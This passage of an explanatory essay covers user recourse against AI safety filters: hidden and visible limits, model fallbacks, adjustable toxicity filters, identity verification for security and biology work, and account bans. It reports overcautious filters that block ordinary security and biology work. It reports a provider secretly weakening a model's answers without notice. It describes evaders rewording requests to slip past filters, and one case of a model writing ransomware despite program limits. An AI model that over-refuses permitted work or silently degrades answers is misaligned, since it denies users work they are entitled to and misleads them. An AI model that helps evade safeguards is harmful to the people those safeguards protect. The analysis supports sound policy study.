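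Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the protests, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

The argument for hiding the limit is serious. An evader who wants to try 50 rewordings against a visible filter needs about 50 requests, because each one shows whether it worked. Under the assumptions above, the same search against a hidden limit would take about 5,000. A competitor who never suspected the limit might build on the weakened code. If evaders can't tell exactly where a filter starts blocking, the company needs a smaller safety margin, so the filter catches fewer innocent requests.

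But secrecy also withholds the same information from honest users, who need it more. A lab training a frontier model can afford 5,000 test requests and has experts who know what a good answer looks like. Such a lab also knew to test, because Anthropic had published the policy. A small developer would probably give up or trust the answer. Users also can't report false positives they don't know about, so Anthropic would have lost one way to check that false positives were rare. Lambert also pointed to an inconsistency, since Anthropic had chosen visible filters for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where evasion could be at least as harmful.

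### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the launch. It apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers would receive a reason when a filter stopped a request. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters, a drawback it had predicted in its original argument. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Lambert credited the company for acting quickly but thought it had not fully restored trust.

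The visible version of this filter still applies to Fable 5.2. Anthropic says it targets a narrow set of tasks, such as distributed training systems, AI chip design, and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. These requests now fall back to Opus 5. Claude's apps notify the user of the switch and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic charges for requests that this filter stops before any output, as it does with the biology filter.

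A developer who really is designing a training system may make no further progress with Fable, because the restricted subject is a feature they are trying to build. The notice is still useful, since the developer can stop rewording the request and take the work to another model. The developer also knows that any flaws in the answer came from Opus 5.

### When the fallback has to be switched on

The answering model's name helps only if a fallback to another model happens. In the medical study, Okonkwo and colleagues never saw another model's name on the 1,945 unanswered questions, most likely because Anthropic requires developers using its API to request the fallback. They treated the name as a "best-effort signal" rather than proof of what had happened inside the system.

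The UK AI Security Institute's testing software also treats fallback as an option. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the option works only on Anthropic's own interface, and the software ignores it with a warning on other companies' cloud services.

Users could not have detected the hidden limits in June from the model's name either. Fable 5 wrote the weakened answers itself, so the name would have been accurate.

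### Rerouting in Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. Fortune (2026) reported that the company reserved the riskiest cybersecurity uses for vetted professionals. Codex's filters sent suspicious requests to the weaker GPT-5.2, and these substitutions left a record.

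A week after the release, a paying user wrote in *Ask HN* (2026) that Codex had become much slower that afternoon and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and saw GPT-5.2 listed as the model that had answered. One explanation offered at the time was a bug that had wrongly flagged some users. The user had to suspect a switch before checking for one, and someone who blamed a busy server would have kept using the weaker model.

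By the end of April, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Codex showed a notice in the product as well as the model's name in the logs. This mattered most for people whose whole account OpenAI had rerouted, because rewording requests or starting new conversations would not bring back GPT-5.3-Codex.

That substitution has ended for ChatGPT subscribers because OpenAI has withdrawn both models from their version of Codex. A user complaint in *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions* dates the removal of GPT-5.3-Codex to June 2. It is less clear whether Codex still reroutes requests between newer models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a different measure for the API, where the company may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity. The page adds that Codex has its own safeguards.

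### Four levels of notice

These cases differ in how much the user learns, and each further detail opens up more actions:

| Notice | Example | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fable 5's original limits on AI development | Trust the answer, or run many tests on tasks with known solutions |
| A generic message | A refusal with no stated category | Discard or double-check the result, retry, report the problem, or use another tool |
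| A named policy area | "cyber" or "frontier_llm" | Also judge whether the flag makes sense and look for a matching verification program |
| A specific reason | "The chip design in your second file triggered this" | Also remove the trigger, or see that the task requires it and stop trying |

Going from no notice to a generic message probably matters most, because users then know there is something to fix. Naming the flagged area can then save them a lot of effort. Ready, for instance, would know at once that a "bio" flag on a travel app was a mistake. A "frontier_llm" flag would be more plausible, but there is no obvious exemption to apply for in that area. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it invited applications to verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences but mentioned none for AI development.

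The specific reason in the table is an invented example. A company worried about users probing its filters could give a generic message or name the policy area. Either would reveal little more than that a filter acted.

Notice can also fail to reach the person who needs it. Anthropic sends the category and the model's name to the business that built the product, which has to pass them on to its customers. That business can also miss a switch itself. When later messages in a conversation go straight to the weaker model after a fallback, the answers carry no marker of a switch, because Fable never received those messages. The developer has to check the model's name on every answer to know which model wrote it.

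## Toxicity filters that users can adjust

*Recourse for Reclamation* (Chien, McKee and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply algorithmic recourse to language models. It let users overrule a filter on a chatbot's answers, whereas a notice only tells them that a filter has acted and leaves the decision with the company. The filter screened for toxicity, meaning rude or offensive language. An offensive answer mostly affects the person who reads it, so a company can more safely give users control over this filter than over one that blocks instructions for a cyberattack.

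### Why filters flag reclaimed slurs

Members of a minority sometimes adopt a slur used against them, which linguists call reclamation. "Queer" was an insult for much of the twentieth century, until activists took it up as a name for themselves. A toxicity filter may still treat it as an insult.

Chien and colleagues used Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Its developers had people label comments as toxic or not, without showing them the surrounding conversation, and trained a model on the averaged labels. The score therefore estimates how likely people are to call a text toxic, not how offensive it is.

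Whether a slur is harmful often depends on who is speaking. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), annotators judged whether posts containing slurs were harmful. They agreed with each other on 83% of posts when told to assume the writer belonged to the group the slur targets, and on 69.5% when told to assume the writer was an outsider. Every model in the study wrongly flagged the great majority of reclaimed slurs. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two classifiers on harmless queer slang, and one flagged 7.81% of the examples and the other 31.16%. Examples with reclaimed slurs got the highest toxicity scores.

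When such a filter checks a chatbot's answers, it can also block plain information. The filter in Chien and colleagues' study flagged an explanation of how society overlooks bisexual people and a list of feminist books that included Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*.

### How a user overrules the filter

The researchers set the filter's two thresholds at 0.35 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

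1. The system removes common words such as "the" from the answer and has Perspective score every remaining pair and triple of neighboring words. The highest score becomes the score for the whole answer.
2. If the score is below 0.35, the user sees the answer as usual.
3. If the score is 0.7 or more, the user gets a stock reply ending in "I don't know" and cannot overrule it.
4. If the score is in between, the user sees a notice with the two highest-scoring phrases and the likely categories, such as "insult" or "identity attack". The notice asks whether the user wants to see the answer.
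5. If the user declines, the system hides the answer and filters those terms for the rest of the session. If the user accepts, the answer appears, and the user can allow the terms from then on, filter them or decide later.

The user's choice becomes another input to the filter's decision. If an answer scores 0.5, the user has recourse because they can choose to see it. If it scores 0.8, the block is a fixed prediction that the user's choice cannot change. A company could use the upper threshold for content that creates legal risk and let users decide about content that is legal but offends some people.

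This design may fail for reclaimed slurs, the words it should help most. If Perspective scores them as high as the classifiers in *SLAyiNG* did, many will be above 0.7, where the user can't override the filter. The exemption also applies to a phrase regardless of its meaning, so allowing a reclaimed slur in a friendly sentence makes it easier for the same slur to get through in a hostile one. And the notice has to display the phrase, even to users who would rather not see it.

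### What the pilot found

Chien and colleagues recruited 30 volunteers through Google DeepMind's internal chat channels on responsible AI and related research. Each volunteer had two conversations about identity, of up to ten minutes each, with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. One used the adjustable filter, and the other used a fixed filter that blocked everything scoring 0.35 or more. The order was random, and the instructions did not explain how the filters differed. Three people failed an attention check, which left 27.

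The average conversation had 4.8 stock replies in 24 exchanges (about one in five) with the fixed filter and 2.4 in 21 (about one in nine) with the adjustable one. Participants rated the chatbot's usability at 66.8 out of 100 with the adjustable filter and 58.9 with the fixed one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.6 to 13.8 points, so the improvement is probably real but could be small.

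Participants who got the notice chose to see the answer every time. When the system then asked about future answers, they said yes 68.3% of the time, said no 14.5% and otherwise put off the decision. The paper counts "yes" as a wish to adjust the filter. But the question on the screen was "should we filter responses like this in the future?", so some participants may have been asking for more filtering. The published pseudocode doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because two of its three branches allow the phrase and none filters it.

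The study's main gap is that it didn't include a comparison with a fixed filter set at 0.7. Since nobody declined to see an answer, such a filter would have shown participants much the same material without asking them anything. They may have liked having a choice, or just getting fewer "I don't know" replies. The study's two versions also scored answers differently, since the fixed one scored each answer as a whole.

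Participants felt less able to change the chatbot's answers when they had the adjustable filter. On a five-point scale, their agreement that the chatbot let them modify its responses was 0.81 points lower, and their agreement that this was easy was 0.72 points lower. Chien and colleagues suggest that the feature raised expectations it did not meet. That seems likely, because participants could choose whether to see an answer but could not change what it said.

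Many of the written complaints were about the stock reply. One participant described an "'I don't know' spiral" that was hard to escape. Another got so many of these replies to questions about race and LGBT rights that they mostly talked about class instead. Some problems were unrelated to the filter, such as a chatbot that kept answering in Chinese.

Chien and colleagues asked no demographic questions, so they cannot tell whether the feature helped people who use reclaimed language. They acknowledge that staff at a technology company are a poor substitute for those communities and recommend working directly with the communities.

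### Asking users or guessing for them

Some later projects try to infer what a user would want without asking. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained a system to estimate from a tweet and its author's profile whether the author belongs to the LGBTQ+ community. They then used that estimate to recognize reclaimed slurs. This approach spares people from answering questions, but it relies on guesses about their sexuality or gender identity, and people who keep it private may get worse results.

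In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) adapted an image generator to individual users. They invented 1,000 users with attributes such as age, religion and mental health, and had a language model infer what each would tolerate. The limits varied by user in seven categories, including hate, violence and sexuality. Three other categories, including illegal content, were off limits to everyone. No real users set these limits, so the study shows that an image model can follow a profile, but not that the profile matches what a person wants.

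*DIY-MOD*, a tool for social media feeds, relies on users' own descriptions of what they want to avoid. In *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025), participants gave these descriptions to a chatbot and could choose, for example, between a warning and a rewritten post. Unlike the participants in the DeepMind pilot, they consistently reported feeling more in control, though one worried that other people would judge them by their filters.

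Developers who want to build on the DeepMind design will need a different scoring service. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help its users move to a replacement.

### Settings in current services

Most adjustable filters today are for developers. According to Google's *Safety settings*, anyone building on the Gemini interface can set a separate threshold for each harm category, and these filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5. Developers cannot turn off other protections. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms these protections cover.

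Microsoft keeps more control. On its Foundry platform, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can choose how severe violent, hateful, sexual or self-harm content must be before the filter blocks it. Turning these filters off requires approval. Only "managed customers" can apply, and Microsoft is not currently accepting new ones. Any customer can turn off the filter that blocks known texts such as song lyrics, but may then lose Microsoft's copyright protection. A similar switch would have helped the developer who wanted a license file from Claude.

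| Service | Who adjusts it | Without approval | With approval | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini interface | Developer | Thresholds for four kinds of harm, including "off" | On Google Cloud, a setting that stops blocking but still returns the scores | Protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons |
| Microsoft Foundry | Developer | Severity thresholds; filters for known text and code | Turning off the filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm | None listed |
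| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Employee | Nothing | Turning off the harmful-content filter for one conversation | Biosecurity, copyright, image and prompt-injection protections |

Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace chatbot, comes closest to the DeepMind design because the person reading the answer can turn the filter off. An administrator first has to give that person access to the setting, and Microsoft recommends limiting access to people who need it, such as investigators and social workers. The setting is cruder than the pilot's filter because it covers all harmful text at once, and once the user turns the filter off, it stays off until they start a new conversation.

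End users still depend on the developer, as they do with Anthropic's fallback setting. If a game studio sets Gemini's filters strictly, a player whose dialogue is blocked cannot loosen them.

A setting also helps only if it controls the filter that caused the block. In *Vertex API image safety might be bugged*, a Google Cloud user reported that a harmless image stayed blocked after a few dozen attempts with different safety settings, although Google's other tools accepted it.

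### Who bears the harm

A simple calculation shows when users can sensibly set their own thresholds. Let v be the value of an answer to the user, s the chance that it does harm, c the cost of that harm to the user, and k the cost to everyone else. A user who considers only their own interests will want the answer when

s < v/c.

Taking everyone into account, the system should show it only when

s < v/(c + k).

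If an offensive answer would harm only the user, the risk limit that user prefers is also the right one. Suppose an answer is worth 1 unit to each of two users, and an offensive one would do 2 units of harm to the first user and 5 to the second. The first should accept a risk of up to 50% and the second only 20%. No fixed limit suits both, so each does better by choosing their own. But if an offensive answer would also do 98 units of harm to other people, the right limit for the first user falls from 50% to 1%. That user would still prefer 50%, and a malicious user would want no limit.

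Toxic text can also harm people other than the user. A user could ask for insults and send them to a classmate, which is why Google's harassment category covers abuse directed at another person. A chatbot makes little difference to a single insult, which anyone could type, but it could greatly help someone run a campaign of thousands of personalized messages. A company could therefore let users read offensive text while limiting how much of it they can produce.

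A company also should not always defer to users about harm to themselves. Lei and colleagues include self-harm among the categories that vary by user. A person in a crisis might turn off the self-harm filter when they most need it, and a child may not understand the risk.

### A novelist, a content moderator and a pathogen researcher

A novelist who writes a brutal battle scene has a strong claim to control the filter, because the novelist reads the scene first and later readers choose to open the book. Yet when Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in AI tools, they found fiction writers complaining that filters blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories. They recommend warnings instead of blocks where possible. The novelist's claim is weaker if the scene includes working instructions for a bomb, which fiction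 rarely needs.

A company can hesitate to allow content such as erotic fiction even when the main risk is to the user. OpenAI announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025 and shelved it in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company first wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. Those risks mainly concern other users, but novelists who write erotica have to wait too. In September there was still no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

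A content moderator needs a model to read and sort abusive posts, which it can't do if a filter blocks them. Google's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* advises developers to turn off Gemini's adjustable filters for this work. The posts already exist, so classifying them puts nobody else at much risk and may protect the people they target. The work does put psychological strain on the moderator, and an employer may be the one who decides to accept that strain. Copilot handles this fairly well because the administrator grants access but the moderator chooses when to use it.

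Even moderators cannot turn off every filter. Google's sample instructions for moderators list child sexual abuse material as a category for Gemini to detect, but a permanent filter blocks such material before the model can classify it. Google returns a code for prohibited content, which usually means this kind of material, so a moderation system could use that code as a signal to send the post to a specialist.

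Pathogen researchers have the weakest case for a personal threshold, even if their research is valuable and they are careful. If an answer helped someone make a virus more contagious, the victims would be people who never saw the answer or agreed to the risk. A slider would also be available to anyone who claimed to be a researcher. Copilot's switch leaves the biosecurity protection on for everyone, including these researchers. A company has to find out who is asking if it wants to give virologists more freedom without also giving it to impostors.

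## Identity verification programs for security and biology work

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began checking who their users are and relaxing some filters for those who pass. OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February. Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program (CVP) in April and later added a program for life scientists. Penetration testers and virologists do work that looks dangerous however they describe it, so verification may be their only way to get a block lifted.

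OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to fix the code or someone who wants to attack it.

### Complaints about Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic launched the CVP alongside Claude Opus 4.7, whose new filter soon drew complaints. In April, users filed more than 30 reports that the filter had blocked harmless content in Claude Code, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. The blocked content included exercises for a security course and prompts in Russian. Some users already had an exemption for security work, but the filter didn't recognize it when they used the API.

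Thirty reports are few for such a busy issue tracker, and an error rate cannot be calculated from a count of complaints. But individual accounts show how ordinary the blocked work could be. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton (2026) described asking Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when programmers record or share changes to their code. The error message linked to the CVP application form, and Helton received approval a few days later.

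In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the filters on its generally available models "block most cyber work", because the company wants to limit what attackers can do with them. Anyone can still use those models to review code or fix known flaws.

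### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026, the CVP had a single level of access. Anthropic now offers three tiers, all of which include its Mythos models:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Penetration tests, writing exploits, building attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
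| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations on any paid plan | Organizations on Enterprise or API plans | Organizations on Enterprise or API plans |
| Users per organization | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individual applicants need a physical government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask them for a live selfie. Organizations also supply their legal name, address and registration number, and one administrator applies for everyone. All applicants describe their security work. Organizations must confirm that they meet certain account security requirements, which become stricter for Defense Access on December 15.

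Red Team Access requires proof of professional standing. A testing firm needs one recognized credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services and provide a redacted contract, test report or client reference. A company's internal team must show that the company runs a serious security program, that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and that the team has relevant skills. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government.

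Anthropic prohibits some requests in every tier, including those for extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent.

Approval covers only an organization's own systems and independent research such as bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A consultant who wants to use the program for clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the consultant's staff run the model and deliver finished results, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it.

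After approval, an administrator on an Enterprise or API plan still has to assign access to the right people. If an API customer exceeds the user limit for its tier, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone.

### Rejected applicants and remaining blocks

Anthropic's instructions describe no appeal for rejected applicants. Applicants can reapply after seven days, which Anthropic recommends mainly to those whose situation has changed or who have stronger evidence. For example, a firm that has since certified a second tester can get a different decision. If a firm believes Anthropic misread its first application, it has to submit much the same evidence again and hope Anthropic interprets it differently.

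An applicant may also have trouble finding out what to change. In October, Anthropic listed general reasons for turning organizations away, including that their main business isn't defensive or that Anthropic can't confirm what they do. It was also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and about places where someone could compel an organization to hand over its access, though a small firm can do little about which country it operates in.

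Anthropic acknowledges that approved users are still sometimes wrongly blocked. If they have the right access and their tier covers the task, their remaining option is to report the false positive, which does not reverse the block.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Access

OpenAI has renamed its program Daybreak Access and split it into two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with filters adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

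Red can allow far more security work than an ordinary account. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that in an internal OpenAI test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may come from the special training rather than looser restrictions.

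Blue reduces blocks and refusals on older models such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models, unless the organization has Red. A researcher with only Blue therefore has to use an older model to get fewer blocks.

An individual applicant must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. The application then has several steps:

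1. The applicant turns on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text message.
2. The applicant registers at least two secure ways to sign in. One must be a physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone.
3. OpenAI checks the applicant's identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that this includes a government ID.
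4. The applicant selects the physical key to use for Daybreak and waits for a decision, which can still be a rejection.

OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* announced stronger protection for verified accounts starting June 1, 2026. The company later set a September deadline for adding a physical key, then moved it to October 1. The key protects against thieves who steal a verified account to get past the filters, but a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

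Organizations follow a different process. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, they fill out an intake form, the identity company Persona checks the business, and OpenAI then reviews whether the organization is suitable. OpenAI gives no target time for a decision.

In August, OpenAI stated that verification did not support "retries or appeals". Applicants can now try again if the verification page offers another attempt, but OpenAI's support staff still cannot override a rejection or explain the checks behind it. Approved users have more recourse when they are wrongly blocked, since they can send support the error message, the request's identification number and a redacted description of the task.

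Users should first check that Daybreak is on. It is off by default, and on some models a developer has to request it each time. Even when it is on, the model itself can still refuse.

### Programs for biologists

The Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers access to Mythos with filters designed for professional research, while the filters for other subjects stay in place. When Anthropic announced the program in September 2026, it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government but did not say how many. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the program as invitation-only at that point. By the release of Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic was inviting applications.

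Outside this program, scientists who verify their profession still cannot use the stronger models for biology. Anthropic has also offered 10,000 free or discounted seats to academic and nonprofit laboratories, and the head of each laboratory must verify their position. Recipients in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus models.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower than Daybreak. It is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, so independent biologists have no equivalent of Daybreak Blue. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before admitting it. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

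### How verification creates recourse

Verification did nothing for the warehouse officer under filter B, which looked only at the answer. A verification program helps in such a case if the company makes the account's status another input to the decision. Write t for the text that the filter checks, and v for the account's status, which is 0 before approval and 1 afterward. The filter's decision is now f(t, v), and the user has recourse if

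f(t, 1) = 1

for some t that keeps the goal features unchanged, and if the user can get v from 0 to 1.

Whether verification unlocks a task depends on the access tier. A defender who needs a working exploit can't get it through Defense Access but may get it through Red Team Access. The company wants to deny requests for prohibited tasks, such as extortion, whether or not the user is verified.

The second condition is less straightforward, because users control only the application and the company controls the approval. The company's decision can be wrong, so applicants need recourse there too. An applicant who is told that a certificate has expired can renew it, but one who is told only that they are "ineligible" cannot tell whether the cause is the document, the account, the country or a software error.

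Verification also affects only the filters that the program covers. An engineer who protects the software of a gene-synthesis company might set off a cybersecurity filter and a biology filter with the same request. The CVP adjusts only the cybersecurity filter, so the biology filter would still block the request.

Modest losses at each stage can add up. Suppose every defender applies, 80% meet the entry requirements, the company approves 90% of those, administrators set up the access correctly for 90% of the approved users, and 90% of the blocked requests fall within the user's tier. If all defenders have equally many blocked requests, the program unblocks

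0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 58%

of them. These figures are invented, but they show why a program can work well for most of the people it admits and still leave many legitimate requests blocked.

### People who cannot get verified

The rules exclude some users regardless of how honest or skilled they are:

| User | Anthropic's CVP | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on a free plan | Not available | Not available to individuals |
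| Independent researcher | Defense Access only | Blue only |
| Individual without a government ID | Cannot verify | Cannot complete the ID check |
| Customer of a third-party platform | Depends on the platform | Available through Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI's approval |
| Organization with zero data retention | Internal use only, and only with an existing exemption | A separate arrangement that Daybreak neither grants nor removes |

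A free user can buy a subscription, although the cost is a bigger burden for a student than for a bank. The limits on independent researchers are harder to get around. A researcher who has to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious would need Red Team Access, which is open only to organizations. A one-person firm could qualify with a recent credit in the firm's name for discovering a flaw. Without such a credential, it would need a second certified tester.

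An employee who cannot get access alone without a passport may still get it through an employer, because a company's administrator verifies once and can then add colleagues. But employees cannot use company-managed accounts to apply as individuals, because OpenAI does not offer Advanced Account Security on those accounts. They need a personal account or an employer that joins Daybreak.

Users of coding tools and other platforms built on Claude can enroll in the CVP only if the platform supports it. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies, cannot yet provide the human review of flagged activity that the program normally requires. Anthropic therefore admits only Bedrock customers with an exemption from data retention. Other Bedrock customers have to wait or use Claude through another service.

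Under zero data retention, an AI company does not keep a customer's requests or the model's answers, which can be important to organizations with confidential data. In April, organizations with this arrangement were not accepted through Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form. Anthropic now admits those with an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. It is also developing a system that stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls, which should let more of these organizations join.

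Location is another barrier. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September only to a set of US organizations, though it was working with the government to add more in the US and abroad. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* reports that the company is tightening restrictions on high-risk organizations and jurisdictions. An honest researcher in an excluded country can do nothing to get approved except move.

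### Users' accounts of failed verification

A security researcher at a large company posted *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* on OpenAI's forum. The researcher had passed Persona's identity check, but OpenAI's page then showed a message that it could not verify their identity or that the account was ineligible, with an instruction to try again. They tried again four or five times with the same result. OpenAI's staff replied that the process allowed no retries or appeals, and later moved the case to a private support ticket.

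OpenAI considers more than identity and warns that passing the check doesn't guarantee approval, so the rejection alone does not prove that the system failed. But an instruction to retry makes little sense if the program allows no retries. The researcher suspected that mistakenly applying through the organization form first had caused a bug. A teammate got in after trying several devices. The researcher had received instant approval for Anthropic's CVP, which suggests that any problem was specific to OpenAI's process.

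Other users reported losing access they already had. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* describes a user who had used Daybreak Blue for more than a month before OpenAI removed it and told them to reapply. They reapplied and were found ineligible, and support could not restore the earlier result. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user described receiving a welcome email and losing access a day later.

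OpenAI has confirmed part of this. It corrected a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and apologized. It did not promise to restore anyone's access, and it judged new applications under its current requirements. Users who had already been admitted could therefore be refused under stricter requirements when they reapplied.

Forum posts can't show how common these failures are, since people who get approved have little reason to post. OpenAI could publish its rejection rate and how often a second attempt succeeds, which would be more informative than the complaints or its own success stories.

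### Enrollment and reported successes

In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* reported that thousands of defenders were enrolled across 2,000 approved organizations. OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and other support for people who protect essential services. Anthropic's CVP pages give no enrollment figure, so the two programs' reach is hard to compare.

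NATO, one of OpenAI's largest reported successes, has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. This shows that a verified organization can do security work on a very large scale, although token use does not measure how many flaws NATO found or fixed. It is also little evidence of how well the process works for a small firm without a dedicated contact at OpenAI.

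Anthropic has also helped people who never applied to a verification program. In September it reported that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter produced 60% fewer false positives than the previous one. In the same announcement, it also described the improvement as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. These measures differ because interventions include requests that the filter correctly stopped.

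The reduction came partly from Anthropic's decision to let Fable users search for vulnerabilities, which meant the filter no longer had to catch those requests. Maintainers could then check their own source code immediately, without an ID or a security key. The change helped penetration testers much less, because Fable 5.1 still passed requests to an Opus model if they involved penetration testing, exploit writing or searching compiled programs for flaws.

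If the filter used to interrupt someone's work ten times a week, a 60% reduction would leave four interruptions a week. Verification might remove nearly all of them, but people who cannot get verified depend entirely on improvements to the default filter.

### Delay, privacy and reliance on the company

A two-day review is a minor inconvenience for a security team that applies before it needs access, but it is too slow for a company that discovers an attack in the morning and needs malware analyzed by noon. Companies are better off applying in advance, although a small business without security staff probably won't know to do so until a filter blocks it.

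Privacy is a bigger concern for some users. *Cybersécurité et IA* (LeMagIT, 2026) describes the CVP as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. Anthropic normally has to keep participants' data to look for misuse, but a malware analyst may be handling files from a client who never agreed to this. Individual applicants must also hand over an identity document. The monitoring has a legitimate purpose, since initial verification can't show what someone will do later.

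Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and its program page describes no appeal against that decision either. Helton compared the program to the identity checks that US banks perform because the law makes them liable for criminal customers. The rules for AI companies are less settled, and Helton was unsure whether Anthropic was trying to prevent harm or protect itself from lawsuits.

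Competition limits one company's power over a user. The researcher whom OpenAI rejected could keep working with Claude. But switching models will not help a person without a government ID get verified, because they will fail both companies' checks.

The companies' best argument for identity verification is that they would otherwise have to offer these abilities to far fewer people. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the company began in April by giving a Mythos model to a small group that protects the world's most critical software. By October, an individual bug hunter could apply for a Mythos model through Defense Access. That expansion would have been hard to justify if every anonymous account had received the same access.

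Anthropic also offers some of the benefit of Mythos without letting users prompt it. Its Claude Security product uses the model to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Enterprise customers can use it because it limits what they can get from the model. This is enough for a team that wants to patch its software, but not for a tester who has to demonstrate an attack.

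The argument for verification is weaker if the checks exclude honest people without stopping prohibited uses. Helton received approval within days in April, and did not consider the verification process "exactly robust". Claude Code then wrote ransomware on request, which the approval did not permit. This was one person's test under the old single-tier program, so it cannot show how the current tiers perform.

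## Account bans, appeals and European law

Rewording a request, starting a new conversation and joining a verification program all require a working account. A banned user loses these options and has little recourse except an appeal.

Anthropic publishes how many banned users appeal and how many succeed. European law treats the loss of an account as more serious than a single blocked answer, although scholars disagree about how much of that law applies to chatbots.

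### How blocks can lead to bans

OpenAI usually responds to problematic content with a warning or a block and bans people only in rare cases of "egregious behavior", according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. But in a 2024 report required by EU law, OpenAI also described an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings, and can shut off a service or close the account as violations accumulate.

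OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account?* lists attempts to get around safety filters among the reasons for a warning. Rewording a legitimate request after a filter blocks it could look like such an attempt.

Opening a second account is not a reliable way to regain access after a ban. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that a ban can extend to the user's other accounts and that the company may try to stop the user from opening new ones.

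### How banned users appeal

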